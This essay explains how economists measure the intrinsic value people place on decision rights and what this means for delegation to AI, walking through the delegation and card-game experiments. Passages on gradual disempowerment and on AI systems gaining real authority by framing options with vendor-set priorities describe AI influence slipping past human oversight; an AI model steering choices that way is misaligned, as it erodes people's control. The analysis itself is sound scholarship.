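# The intrinsic value people place on decision rights and the pressure to delegate to AI

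## Decision rights and why people might value them

A decision right is the recognised power to make a particular choice, including the power to delegate it. People hold many such rights, such as the right to choose where to work, which medical treatment to accept and how to invest. In economic experiments, many people give up money to keep a decision right even though having control doesn't improve their outcome. This preference matters more now that AI systems can make choices people used to make themselves, often with better results.

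Suppose an investor has 10,000 dollars to put into funds for a year. She can pick the funds herself and earn 500 dollars on average, or let an AI system pick them and earn 600 on average after fees. If she cares only about money, she should let the system pick. If she knows these figures and still picks the funds herself, she is giving up an average of 100 dollars for something other than money. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) mentions a similar investor, who avoids a more skilled financial agent, though that agent is human.

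Delegation means passing a decision right from one party, the principal, to another person, a team or a machine, called the delegate. (Economists usually call the delegate "the agent", which is easy to confuse with an AI agent, software that carries out tasks on its own.) A decision right has instrumental value to the extent that it leads to outcomes its holder prefers, and intrinsic value if it is worth something to its holder beyond that. For the investor, choosing for herself has 100 dollars less instrumental value than delegating. If she still prefers to choose, and nothing else explains her preference, the choosing itself must be worth at least 100 dollars to her.

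### Putting a price on a choice

Fund returns are uncertain, so the comparison has to account for risk. Economists call an uncertain prospect a lottery, which is a list of possible payoffs and their probabilities. Its expected value is the average payoff, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the investor's own picks give her an even chance of gaining 1,000 dollars or nothing, and the system's picks give her an even chance of 1,200 dollars or nothing. The expected values are 500 and 600 dollars. If she dislikes risk, she values an even chance of 1,000 dollars at less than a sure 500. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure payment she would find exactly as good. If her certainty equivalents are 450 dollars for her own picks and 540 for the system's, keeping the choice is equivalent to losing a sure 90 dollars.

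The control premium is the payoff a person gives up to keep a decision. Her willingness to pay is the most she would give up. If she refuses to delegate to an AI system that would earn her 90 dollars more, that shows only that her willingness to pay is at least 90 dollars. To find the maximum, one could raise the system's returns step by step until she no longer minded who chose. If that happened when the system would earn her 130 dollars more than her own choice, her willingness to pay would be 130 dollars. Willingness to pay could also be negative, since a person who dislikes choosing might pay to have someone else do it.

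A control premium does not by itself establish intrinsic value. The investor may be overconfident and expect her own funds to earn 700 dollars. She may have an illusion of control, believing that her involvement improves the odds when it does not. She may dislike betting on a system whose odds she cannot judge, or distrust the company that sells it. Any of these could keep her from delegating even if she places no value on choosing for herself. Owens and colleagues therefore define the premium more narrowly, calculating the loss from the person's own estimate of the odds. This excludes overconfidence but can still include a dislike of unknown odds. The wider definition covers the whole loss whatever the reason, which makes studies easier to compare, provided one asks each time which reasons contribute to the loss.

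Why people give up money to keep control also affects whether the loss is a mistake. Owens and colleagues point out that losing money through a false belief plainly leaves a person worse off, but it is much less clear that spending money on a real preference for control does. Better information would help an investor with a false belief, while one who values control may be getting what she pays for.

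Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, write the separation as a sum. In slightly simplified form, a person keeps a choice when

(worth of her own pick) − (expected worth of the delegate's pick) + d > p

where p is any fee for keeping the choice and d is what choosing is worth to her in itself. The difference between the two picks is the instrumental part. For the investor it is 450 − 540 = −90, so with no fee she keeps the choice only if d is more than 90. Freundt and colleagues confine d to the wish to make decisions about one's own consequences oneself. They set it apart from a taste for influencing other people and from a wish to be free of interference. Many decision rights mix these together. A manager who clings to a budget may enjoy deciding, or may enjoy the power over colleagues that comes with it, and a single figure for what she gives up will not distinguish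 the two.

### Formal and real authority

A person can keep a decision right and still lose most of the influence that should go with it, so the investor's choice is less all-or-nothing than it looks. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A person can have formal authority without real authority when they lack the information to use their right to decide.

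A regional manager in a retail chain might have to approve every new shop, with a subordinate scouting the sites and proposing one. The manager could refuse, but she has forty other files to review and has not seen the site, and she would probably do worse by picking another one blind. So she signs each time, and the subordinate in practice decides where the shops open, even though the formal decision is hers. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it is sensible for an uninformed superior as long as the subordinate's aims are not too far from her own.

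A little algebra shows how much the signature is worth. Let B be the profit from the site that is best for the manager, and let E be the probability that she learns enough to identify it. The subordinate becomes informed with probability e and then proposes the site he likes best, which yields on average a fraction α of B. Leaving aside the cost of effort, expected profit is

- E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B if the manager keeps formal authority
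- e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B if she delegates it

Suppose the manager's preferred project earns her 100 (B), she has a 10% chance of being informed (E), the subordinate has an 80% chance (e), and there is a 70% chance that the subordinate's preferred project is also hers (α). If she keeps formal authority, she chooses the project herself 10% of the time and approves the subordinate's proposal 72% of the time. In the remaining 18%, neither of them knows enough to act. Her expected profit is 60.4, compared with 58 if she delegates. The difference is only 2.4 because formal authority can change the outcome only when both of them are informed, which happens 8% of the time. Delegation can even be more profitable, because a subordinate who can't be overruled has more reason to investigate. If that raised e to 0.9, expected profit under delegation would be 64.

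The same model explains why real authority tends to shift to a good delegate. The manager's gain from informing herself is B minus what she would have had by signing, or (1 − α·e)·B. With the numbers above, that is 44. If the subordinate were right more often and shared her aims more closely, with α and e both at 0.95, it would fall to just under 10, so she would have less reason to check. Overload and urgent deadlines also shift real authority to the delegate, because they make checking harder.

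Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI. He argues that a system that proposes the menu of options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even though managers keep the formal sign-off. His experiments do not test this extension of the theory directly, since they examine how far language models will change their recommendations and do not observe managers. The analogy also has a gap, because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has private interests that pull his proposals away from what the manager wants, and it is not obvious what the equivalent is for software. Park's answer is the vendor, whose training builds priorities into the system that the organisation using it can neither see nor renegotiate.

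In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which tasks people would hand to AI agents, participants often favoured letting the software do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final decision. Keeping the final decision gives a person formal authority, but how much real authority they have depends on whether they know enough, and have enough time, to say no.

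A right to reverse decisions afterwards has a similar weakness. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which the principal lets the delegate act but can take back control at a cost, as a legislature can impeach a president. The principal steps in only when the stakes exceed that cost. If undoing one of the system's trades cost the investor 50 dollars in fees and effort, she would accept any trade that lost her less than that.

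### Why control might matter for its own sake

In Aghion and Tirole's model, people value authority only for the outcomes it brings them. Employees care about their clothing and hairstyle and are willing to pay for authority over them, so an employer who leaves these choices to them can offer a lower wage. But if the employer would have picked the same clothes anyway, the right to choose them would be worth nothing to the employee.

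This is the usual treatment in economics, and Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, set out what it implies. In standard theory, a set of options is worth only as much as the option a person picks from it, so removing the others leaves her exactly as well off. If the AI system buys precisely the funds the investor would have bought, then on this view she has lost nothing. Sen considered it an open question whether economists were right to ignore anything else she might have lost. Following the economist John Hicks, he noted that the classical economists had not ignored it, and that those in Adam Smith's tradition treated efficiency as a secondary argument for economic freedom.

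Nussbaum (2011) writes in *Creating Capabilities*, "Options are freedoms, and freedom has intrinsic value." In an example she borrows from Sen, a fasting person and a starving person are equally short of food, but the fasting person could eat. In the approach they developed, Sen and Nussbaum judge a society by its people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes practical reason and control over one's environment. A capability is an opportunity that its holder may leave unused, so people need not make every decision themselves. An investor who delegates a choice and can easily take it back has given up little, but she would give up more if she could not undo the handover. Nussbaum observes that virtually everyone who uses the approach would prohibit slavery even when a person enters it by voluntary contract.

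John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person of tolerable sense does best to lay out his life in his own way, because he chose it and not because of any merit it has apart from him. That is close to a pure statement of intrinsic value. His other main argument treats choosing partly as a means to choosing well later. He held that people exercise judgement, discernment and self-control only when they choose, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone guided along a good path by others might avoid harm and still be the lesser for it. Nussbaum similarly writes that people can lose a developed ability if they have no opportunity to use it. An investor who keeps making her own decisions for this reason is trying to develop her judgement over the long term, and researchers who counted only this year's returns would mistake her motive for a taste for control.

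Mill, Sen and Nussbaum make claims about what is valuable, but whether people in fact want control, and would pay for it, is a question for psychology. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, hold that people have innate psychological needs for competence, relatedness (connection with others) and autonomy, and that nobody thrives for long without meeting all three. This is probably the most common psychological reason for expecting people to value decision rights, but it supports that expectation less directly than it seems to. Deci and Ryan define autonomy as volition, the sense that what one does accords with who one is, and they object to equating it with independence. An investor who gladly lets someone else manage her savings so that she has her evenings free may be acting autonomously. They also suspect that an unusually strong desire for control compensates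 for earlier experiences in which a need went unmet. If so, a high willingness to pay for control may reflect past frustration more than the strength of the need.

Deci and Ryan also argue that people whose psychological needs go unmet more readily adapt in ways that weaken their direct attempts to meet those needs, whereas a hungry person looks harder for food. If they are right, people who had lost control over many of their decisions would not necessarily fight to get it back.

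Economists sometimes invoked a taste for autonomy, mostly to explain what their models could not, such as why people accept lower earnings to work for themselves or to do science. Freundt and colleagues object that this unexplained remainder is not evidence of such a preference, since it may just as well come from a variable that was badly measured or left out. Surveys have a similar problem, because a person who says that choice matters to her may be thinking of what choice gets her. To isolate intrinsic value, a researcher has to know what the decision is worth to each person as a means to an outcome and subtract that from the total value the person places on it.

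The size of the remainder matters because it sets how much better a delegate must be before people will delegate. An investor who cares only about returns delegates as soon as the AI system does slightly better than she does, whereas one who would pay 130 dollars to choose for herself waits until it does better by more than that amount. Across millions of such decisions, this preference would slow the handover to AI. Some researchers worry about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over society through many small handovers to AI rather than a sudden takeover. If people's willingness to pay for control is one of the things slowing that process, it could speed up if they grow used to delegating and stop paying, or if they can no longer afford to pay because competitors who delegate earn more. Experiments can establish whether the preference exists and how large it is, but its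 effect on the future of human influence has to be inferred, and the evidence for that inference is only partial.

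## How experimenters measured the intrinsic value of a decision right

Letting people keep or delegate a decision does not show whether those who keep it value control or have some other reason. To separate these motives, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, first had people play a game. Each person's choices revealed two lotteries that they found equally attractive, one that came with keeping a decision and one that came with delegating it. The experimenters then asked the same people what each lottery was worth, without mentioning control or delegation. If a person now valued the lottery that had come with control less than the other, the difference must be the value they placed on control itself.

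Economists had already tried to estimate the value of control from the prices buyers pay for controlling blocks of company shares. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) note that those prices capture money and other benefits that any buyer would enjoy, but can miss satisfaction that only a particular owner would feel. Earlier experiments had also found under-delegation, meaning that people kept decisions that would have paid more if delegated, but had not established why.

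### The delegation game

Each game pairs two strangers, a principal and a delegate. The principal starts with the right to carry out a project, and whoever ends up with that right chooses which version of the project to carry out and how much effort to put in. Version P is at least as good as version A for the principal, and the reverse is true for the delegate. Effort is a number from 0 to 100 that the player buys, and it equals the percentage chance that the project succeeds.

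In game 1, the principal gets 220 points if P succeeds and 190 if A succeeds. The delegate gets 190 from P and 220 from A. If the project fails, each gets 100. An effort of E gives an E% chance of success and costs 0.01 × E² points, so a 60% chance costs 36 points and a 90% chance costs 81. Only the player who decides pays for effort. If the principal delegates, she avoids this cost, but she gets the project she likes less, and the delegate sets its chance of success.

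Both players choose a project and an effort before they know which of them will decide. The principal also sets a minimum effort for the delegate. If the delegate's effort is at least that high, he gets the decision right and his choices take effect; otherwise the principal keeps the right and her choices take effect. Principals played ten games of this kind, each with a different delegate, and learned no results until the end of the session.

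Consider a principal who is selfish and risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her own average payoff. If she keeps the decision in game 1, she picks P and expects

100 + 1.2 × E − 0.01 × E²

points, since each percentage point of success is worth 1.2 points to her. This is highest at an effort of 60, where she expects 100 + 72 − 36 = 136. If she delegates, she expects the delegate to pick A. Each percentage point of success is then worth only 0.9 points to her, but she pays nothing for it, so an effort of e from him gives her 100 + 0.9 × e. At e = 40 this also comes to 136. She should therefore require an effort of 40.

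If she does, she will probably end up delegating and earn more by doing so. A selfish and risk-neutral delegate who picks A faces the same payoffs and costs as she does with P, so he too chooses an effort of 60. She then earns 154 points on average. A principal who required 70 would keep the decision and earn 136 points, 18 fewer.

### Why principals should state their true requirement

The method works only if the principal sets her requirement at the effort that makes her indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. Suppose that effort is 40. If she requires only 30 and the delegate picks 35, she delegates and expects 131.5 points, when she could have expected 136 by keeping the decision. If she requires 50 and the delegate picks 45, she keeps the decision and expects 136 points, when she could have expected 140.5 by delegating. Requiring 40 avoids both losses. She can't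 make the delegate work harder by demanding more, because he chooses his effort without seeing her requirement.

In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not what she pays, so she has no reason to misstate the item's worth to her. The delegation game has the same logic, because the requirement affects whether the principal delegates but not how much effort she gets if she does.

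She also doesn't need to guess how hard the delegate will work. If she thinks he is lazy, she will expect to keep the decision more often, but 40 is still the point at which she would switch. If she simply chose between keeping and delegating, her choice would depend heavily on that guess. Bartling and colleagues explain that this choice would also depend on her attitudes to risk, to other people's payoffs and to unknown odds, none of which the experimenter observes. Her requirement reflects all those attitudes but doesn't depend on her guess about his effort.

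The principal's belief about which project the delegate will choose still matters. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), who repeated the experiment in France and Japan, point out in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* that the method assumes principals expect the delegate to choose A. Suppose a selfish, risk-neutral principal thought he was equally likely to choose A or P. Each percentage point of success under delegation would then be worth 1.05 points to her, and she would require an effort of only about 34. The experimenters, assuming he would choose A, would construct a delegation lottery worth 131 points, although she had expected 136. This error would make the intrinsic value she places on the decision right look smaller than it is, so it cannot explain why people appear to value control.

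### Valuing the lotteries without the decision

The principal's choices in each game define two lotteries. She faces the control lottery if she keeps the decision and uses the project and effort she chose for herself. In game 1, with project P and an effort of 60, this lottery gives her a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, after deducting the points she spends on effort. She faces the delegation lottery if the delegate picks project A and only just meets her requirement. With a requirement of 40, this lottery gives her a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100.

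In the second part of the session, principals saw all twenty lotteries from their ten games in random order and stated a certainty equivalent for each. Nobody told them that the lotteries came from their own earlier choices. Each lottery also paid another participant, picked at random, what the delegate would have received, so the consequences for a second person were the same as in the game.

To give people a reason to answer truthfully, the experimenters used a method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak introduced in 1964. After the principal states her certainty equivalent, a computer randomly draws a sure payment between the lottery's lowest and highest payoffs. She receives this payment if it is at least as high as the amount she stated, and otherwise she plays the lottery. Her answer doesn't affect the size of the draw, so she does best by stating the sure amount she values as much as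 the lottery.

At the requirement she set, the principal was indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. Bartling and colleagues write this as

certainty equivalent of the control lottery + intrinsic value = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery

and the measure follows by subtraction:

intrinsic value = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery − certainty equivalent of the control lottery

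Someone who likes control puts a higher price on the delegation lottery because it includes compensation for giving up the decision. She refused to delegate unless the delegate offered her a better gamble than the one she could get by deciding herself.

For the selfish, risk-neutral principal who requires 40 in game 1, both lotteries are worth 136 points, so her intrinsic value is zero. If a principal with the same attitude to money requires 60 instead, her control lottery is still worth 136, but her delegation lottery is a 60% chance of 190 and a 40% chance of 100, which is worth 154. She treated the two as equally good when one came with control, so control is worth 18 points to her, or about 13% of the value of the control lottery.

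### What the experiment found

On average, principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries. Bartling and colleagues found a positive average value for 83% of principals and in all ten games. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment in Cologne and measured 17.0% for individuals, in a paper also called *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. The sums are small. Ferreira and colleagues calculate from the original data that control was worth 27 points on average, which would be about 68 cents at the rate they themselves paid in France.

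The games differ in how much is at stake and how much the players' interests conflict. The table shows the first five from the point of view of a selfish, risk-neutral principal. Games 6 to 10 are the same games with the payoffs and the cost of effort doubled.

| Game | Her payoff if P succeeds | Her payoff if A succeeds | Her best effort | Expected payoff from keeping | Requirement at which she is indifferent | Gain from 10 more points of the delegate's effort |
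|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 190 | 60 | 136 | 40 | 9 |
| 2 | 280 | 235 | 90 | 181 | 60 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 180 | 140 | 40 | 116 | 40 | 4 |
| 4 | 220 | 160 | 60 | 136 | 60 | 6 |
| 5 | 260 | 260 | 80 | 164 | 40 | 16 |

The value people placed on control, measured in points, rose when the payoffs doubled. It would have stayed the same if people were willing to pay a fixed sum for control. Bartling and colleagues take this as a sign that the result matters outside the laboratory, where decisions involve far more than a few euros. They mention the planned merger of the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham, which fell through in 1998 because the top executives could not agree on who would decide what. The companies merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive had retired. The example is consistent with the result, but the executives also had salaries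 and careers to protect, and nobody separated those interests from the value they placed on control itself.

The intrinsic value was lower when the conflict of interest was high. In game 4, for example, the principal earns 60 points less from the delegate's project than from her own, while in game 5 she earns the same from both. The principal has more reason to keep the decision when the delegate wants something different, but that reason is instrumental. Her lower earnings from the delegate's project already reduce the value of the delegation lottery, so the loss does not count towards intrinsic value.

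A crude habit could produce both of these patterns. Suppose a principal adds 20 to the correct requirement in every game, perhaps as a safety margin. The last column of the table shows that extra effort from the delegate is worth more when interests align, and twice as much in games 6 to 10. Her apparent intrinsic value would therefore be 18 points in game 1 and 36 in game 6, its doubled version. It would be 12 in game 4 and 32 in game 5. The experiment gives better evidence that principals demanded too much from delegates than it does about how a taste for control varies with the situation.

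Principals who valued the decision right highly in one game tended to do so in others, which suggests a fairly stable trait, but the consistency was only moderate. Ferreira and colleagues used the same measure of consistency, Cronbach's alpha, which runs from zero to one and is higher when a person's results in different games agree more closely. They found alphas between 0.47 and 0.75 in France and Japan. A single game is therefore a poor guide to how much a person values control, and even an average over ten games is a rough one.

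### Why the expected payoffs differ by less

The average gap between the control and delegation lotteries is 16.7% when measured by what principals said the lotteries were worth, but 7.1% when measured by expected payoffs. An example that Ferreira and colleagues use to explain the method shows how the two measures can differ. A principal in game 1 chooses P with an effort of 50 and requires 40 from the delegate. Her control lottery is an even chance of 195 or 75 points, with an expected payoff of 135. Her delegation lottery has an expected payoff of 136. The expected payoffs differ by one point, but if she states certainty equivalents of 140 for the control lottery and 160 for the delegation lottery, her measured intrinsic value is 20 points.

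Risk aversion can affect a principal's answers even if she makes no mistake. If a project fails, a principal who kept the decision has still paid for her effort, so this control lottery can leave her with 75 points, whereas the delegation lottery never pays less than 100. A risk-averse principal will therefore discount the control lottery more. If she had no taste for control, she would be willing to delegate at a requirement below 40, accepting a lower average payoff in return for less risk. Comparing expected payoffs would then give a negative intrinsic value when the true value was zero. The experimenters collected certainty equivalents to correct for this.

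The correction depends on people accurately stating what an unfamiliar lottery is worth to them, and more than half of the 16.7% comes from those answers. The 7.1% does not rely on them. It measures how much more a delegate would have to earn for people, on average, before they would delegate, so it is the more practical figure for an employer who cares about average profit. The 16.7% is the better estimate of how much people value control if their stated certainty equivalents are accurate.

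### Other explanations for the gap

Risk aversion by itself cannot create a gap between the certainty equivalents. Suppose a cautious principal with no taste for control values her control lottery at 120 points. She will set her requirement so that the delegation lottery is also worth 120 to her, and in the second part she will value both at 120. Social preferences, meaning that she cares about what the other player earns, cannot create a gap either. Generosity or envy would affect both her requirement and her valuations, because the lotteries in the second part pay another participant the same amounts.

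A dislike of ambiguity, or unknown odds, should not create a gap either. In the delegation game, the principal does not know what effort the delegate has chosen, but she sets the lowest effort at which she will delegate. If she sets it at 40, she compares her own project with one that has a 40% chance of success, and if she delegates, the actual chance will be at least that high.

These arguments assume that people weigh the same lottery in the same way in both parts, which can fail to be true. Psychologists have long known of preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Typically they choose the gamble with the better chance of winning and overprice the one with the larger prize. In game 1, the delegation lottery with a requirement of 40 has the smaller chance of winning and a slightly larger prize, so preference reversals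 could produce a gap even if people placed no value on control. Ferreira and colleagues report that their own results are robust to explanations based on preference reversals or reciprocity. Reciprocity might matter because the delegate in the game chose his own effort, while the other participant in the second part did nothing to deserve reward or punishment.

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, would cancel out in the same way as risk aversion if people counted the same outcomes as losses in both parts, but they might not. Having 64 points after paying for effort may feel like a loss when it appears as one of two payoffs in a lottery, but less so to a principal who has just chosen the effort herself. The experimenters therefore measured loss aversion separately. In the version Ferreira and colleagues used in France, participants accepted or refused gambles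 with an even chance of winning 5 euros or losing between 1 and 6 euros. Those who refused more gambles did not place a higher intrinsic value on the decision right. Buffat and colleagues found no correlation either, and report that the original study had found none.

Illusion of control is a more serious alternative explanation. In the game, an effort of 60 gives a 60% chance of success no matter who chose it. Suppose a selfish, risk-neutral principal believes that it gives her a 70% chance when she is in charge. She expects 148 points from keeping the decision in game 1, so she delegates only if the agent's effort is at least about 53. In the second part, which shows her the true odds, she values the control lottery at 136 points and the delegation lottery at 148. The experimenters would record the 12-point difference as intrinsic value, although it came from her mistake about probabilities.

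The original experiment included a separate test for the illusion of control, and people who showed it did not place a higher intrinsic value on decision rights. Ferreira and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay to stop two rolling electronic dice themselves rather than let the dice stop automatically. The numbers changed too fast for anyone to pick one. About two thirds of French participants and 72% of Japanese participants would pay nothing, and willingness to pay did not predict the intrinsic value participants placed on decision rights. But a person may know that she can't influence dice and still feel that things go better when she makes the decisions.

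Sloof and von Siemens (2014), in *Illusion of Control and the Pursuit of Authority*, tested this belief more directly. Their 138 participants tried two tasks, adding numbers and counting letters, and nearly all preferred adding. They then had to repeat one of the tasks, which was selected by a choice between "Task A" and "Task B", and nobody knew which label stood for which task. Participants could pay up to 50 cents to have their own choice count instead of another participant's. They also estimated how likely each choice was to get them the task they wanted. Both probabilities were 50%, but 26% of participants believed their own choice was more likely to succeed.

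Participants with this illusion offered 26 cents on average, compared with 16 cents for everyone else. Sloof and von Siemens multiplied each person's imagined advantage by the extra money that person could expect from the preferred task, and concluded that illusion might explain at least 44% of what people would pay. They did not vary the illusion experimentally, so their results don't show that it caused people to pay more. Participants who correctly gave 50% for both choices still offered 15 cents on average, though they had nothing to gain. An illusion of control may therefore account for some of the value that Bartling and colleagues measured, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. How much is hard to say, because Bartling and colleagues told participants the odds, whereas Sloof and von Siemens did not.

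Confusion is the hardest explanation to exclude, because the game is complicated. A principal has to choose a project, find the best effort given a rising cost, and then work out what effort from someone else would be equally good. In the replications, people could start only after answering questions about the rules, but understanding the rules is easier than finding the best choice. If mistakes were equally likely in either direction, they would mostly cancel out in the average. Errors in setting the requirement might do so. Errors in choosing one's own effort do not, because any departure from the best effort lowers the expected payoff of the control lottery. In game 1 that payoff is

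136 − 0.01 × (E − 60)²

so a principal who chooses an effort of 80, or of 40, has a control lottery worth only 132. If she also requires 40, as though she had chosen well, the 4 points she lost through her mistake will look like a taste for control.

Some evidence suggests that mistakes of this kind are not the main cause. Ferreira and colleagues gave their participants a test of abstract reasoning, in which they picked the pattern that completed a design. If confusion produced the gap, people who scored higher should have shown a smaller gap, but scores were unrelated to its size. The participants were all university students, though, and a wider range of people might have given a different result.

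Freundt and colleagues, including Herz, who helped design the 2014 experiment, have since pointed out that the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, used to elicit the certainty equivalents, gives reliable answers only if people choose consistently. The 2014 experimenters inferred the value of control by subtracting one stated certainty equivalent from another, rather than asking principals to price control directly, so errors in either one carry over into the result. With ten games per person, random errors average out to some extent, and the close match between the original result and the one in Cologne is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a replication that uses the same procedure would repeat any systematic error in it.

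### Liking control and disliking subordination

Even a perfectly accurate measurement would not show what it is about control that people value. Let V(c) be the value a principal places on being in control, apart from the payoffs, and V(d) the value she places on having someone else decide. At her requirement,

certainty equivalent of the control lottery + V(c) = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery + V(d)

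so the gap between the certainty equivalents equals V(c) − V(d). An intrinsic value of 18 points may belong to a principal who enjoys deciding and does not mind when others do it, with V(c) at 18 and V(d) at zero. It may equally belong to one who gets no pleasure from deciding but hates being subject to another person's decision, with V(c) at zero and V(d) at −18. The experiment would not distinguish the two, though they might behave quite differently if the delegate were not a person.

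The decision right in this game also gives the principal power over someone else, since her project and effort determine the delegate's payoff as well as her own. Bartling and colleagues cite Adam Smith, who told his students in the 1760s that a democracy of slave-owners would never abolish slavery, because of their "love of domination and authority". A principal with a milder form of that motive would also demand extra effort before delegating, and the experimenters would count that extra effort as part of the intrinsic value of her decision right. To find out which motives principals had, Ferreira and colleagues varied who or what they could delegate to.

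## What people pay to make a choice themselves

Researchers can separate a desire to choose from a desire for power by changing the delegate or, more directly, by asking people what they would pay to make a choice that affects nobody else. Freundt and colleagues used the direct method with 1,422 people online, who were willing to give up 5% of the value of the choice on average. Earlier experiments found larger sacrifices, but those had more possible explanations.

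### Keeping authority at a loss

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game. A principal and a delegate see 36 cards. One lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. Of the other 35, one is best for the principal, one is best for the delegate, and the rest pay nothing. The principal first decides whether to keep the right to pick a card or pass it to the delegate. Each player then buys a chance of seeing all the cards, with a 60% chance, for example, costing 9 points. The player without the decision right recommends a card, and the player with it picks one.

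In two of the four main versions of the game, the principal gets 40 points from her best card and 35 from the delegate's. She has little to lose by letting him pick, and he searches harder when she can't overrule him. If both players calculate correctly and care only about their average earnings, she should always delegate. She would expect 24.0 points from delegating and 23.3 from keeping control in one version, and 25.6 and 23.3 in the other. Principals delegated in only 35.5% and 42.7% of rounds. They did respond to the incentives, since they delegated in only about 15% of rounds in the two versions where keeping control paid better. The main game and its follow-ups had 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich.

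Principals who delegated earned 30% more than those who kept control in one version and 45% more in the other. In theory, delegating should have raised earnings by only 3% and 10%. The actual gaps were wider largely because players in charge searched too hard, while many of those not in charge did not search at all. The gaps therefore don't measure what principals were willing to pay for control, since a principal who did not foresee this behavior would not have known how much she was giving up.

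Fehr and colleagues therefore asked principals how hard they expected the delegate to search. Given those expectations, and assuming the principal would have searched sensibly after delegating, 68% of decisions to keep control in one version and 92% in the other lowered her expected earnings. Assuming she would have stopped searching altogether, the shares were still 47% and 75%. Inexperience doesn't explain much of this either. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger gain from delegating, principals delegated in only 56.5% of the last 25 rounds.

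Fehr and colleagues think people keep control mainly because they hate being overruled. A principal who delegates may find her best card and then see the delegate pick his own. She gets 35 points, the same as if she had found nothing. Yet principals in the 50-round version rated this experience 4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.0 when they had found nothing. In the main game, principals who had just been overruled were less likely to delegate in the next round. In another version, principals could not search after delegating, so they could not be overruled. They delegated in 67% of rounds, compared with 41% in a version where the theoretical gain from delegating was about the same.

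The principal may be anticipating regret, because once she has seen the cards, she knows she could have had 40 points. As evidence, Fehr and colleagues report that people who refused more gambles with an even chance of winning or losing money in a separate task also delegated less. But other economists use almost the same task to measure loss aversion, so the result may reflect that instead.

If regret is the reason, principals were paying to avoid feeling bad afterwards, which is not quite the same as valuing the choice. That feeling depends on finding out what they missed. When they couldn't find out, they still kept control in a third of rounds, but even this is hard to interpret because the game does not separate a taste for control from attitudes to risk.

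### Betting on oneself

Owens and colleagues removed the conflict of interest. Their participants previewed logic questions for 15 seconds each, half from a quiz they would take and half from a quiz a stranger would take. After each preview, they estimated the chance that whoever took the quiz would answer correctly. They learned only later that they would choose between pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet paid 20 dollars if they answered a certain question correctly, and the other paid the same if the stranger answered a different question correctly.

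Both bets pay the same, so even a cautious person should take the one she thinks is more likely to win. Suppose a participant gives herself a 50% chance and the stranger 55%. If she bets on herself, she gives up 5% of 20 dollars, or 1 dollar, on average. This figure is based on her own estimates, so it already accounts for any overconfidence.

Owens and colleagues reported in 2014 that participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, although their own estimates justified doing so only 56.4% of the time. The 2012 working paper version reported a narrower gap, 59.9% against 56.3%. Both versions estimated that participants gave up an average of 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

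That range depends on what one assumes about people who never took the less likely bet. In the working paper, 69 of 84 participants behaved as though they had a fixed margin, betting on themselves unless the stranger's chance was higher by more than that amount. Someone who bets on herself when the chances are equal, and always bets on the stranger when his chance is 20 points higher, could have a margin anywhere between 0 and 20 points. Taking the midpoint gives an average margin of 6 percentage points, worth 1.19 dollars. If one assumes instead that people who never took the less likely bet had no margin, the average falls to 3 points, or 62 cents. Under that assumption, 18 participants would pay for control, 6 would pay to avoid it, and the other 45 would do neither.

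The true premium could be higher because of how the experimenters paid participants for their estimates. A participant who reported a higher chance of answering correctly was more likely to have her payment depend on her own answer instead of a random draw. If she preferred that, she had a reason to exaggerate, and the experimenters would then have counted some of her taste for control as overconfidence.

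People may also bet on themselves to avoid unknown odds, since they usually know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's. Owens and colleagues tested this by telling some participants the stranger's own estimate, and telling others that estimate along with his score on an earlier quiz and how many people had solved the question before. The average margin rose with more information, from 4.1 percentage points in the least informed group to 7.7 in the best informed group. But when the experimenters pooled all the choices, the excess of bets on oneself nearly disappeared in the best informed group, which had only 26 members. Aversion to unknown odds is probably not the main reason people bet on themselves, but this test is too small to rule it out.

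These participants may also have been paying for something other than the right to decide. Betting on themselves made their pay depend on their own performance, but it gave them no extra decision to make, since everyone took the quiz whichever bet they chose. Someone might bet on themselves out of pride, or because the quiz is more fun with money on it, and still be happy to let others choose their pension fund.

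### Refusing a better adviser

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) had people guess which of two coloured shapes would pay off. In some trials a correct guess won £10, and in others an incorrect guess lost £10. There was no pattern, so everyone was right half the time. After 120 practice trials, participants could either guess for themselves or delegate to an "artificial advisor", which they knew was a computer algorithm. Before each decision they saw the advisor's success rate and its fee.

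In a trial where participants can win £10, guessing for themselves earns £5 on average, while delegating to a free adviser that is right 80% of the time earns £8. To maximise their expected winnings, the 50 participants in the analysis should have delegated in half the trials, but they did so in only 29%. They kept about 48% of the choices they should have delegated, and delegated only 5% of those they should have kept.

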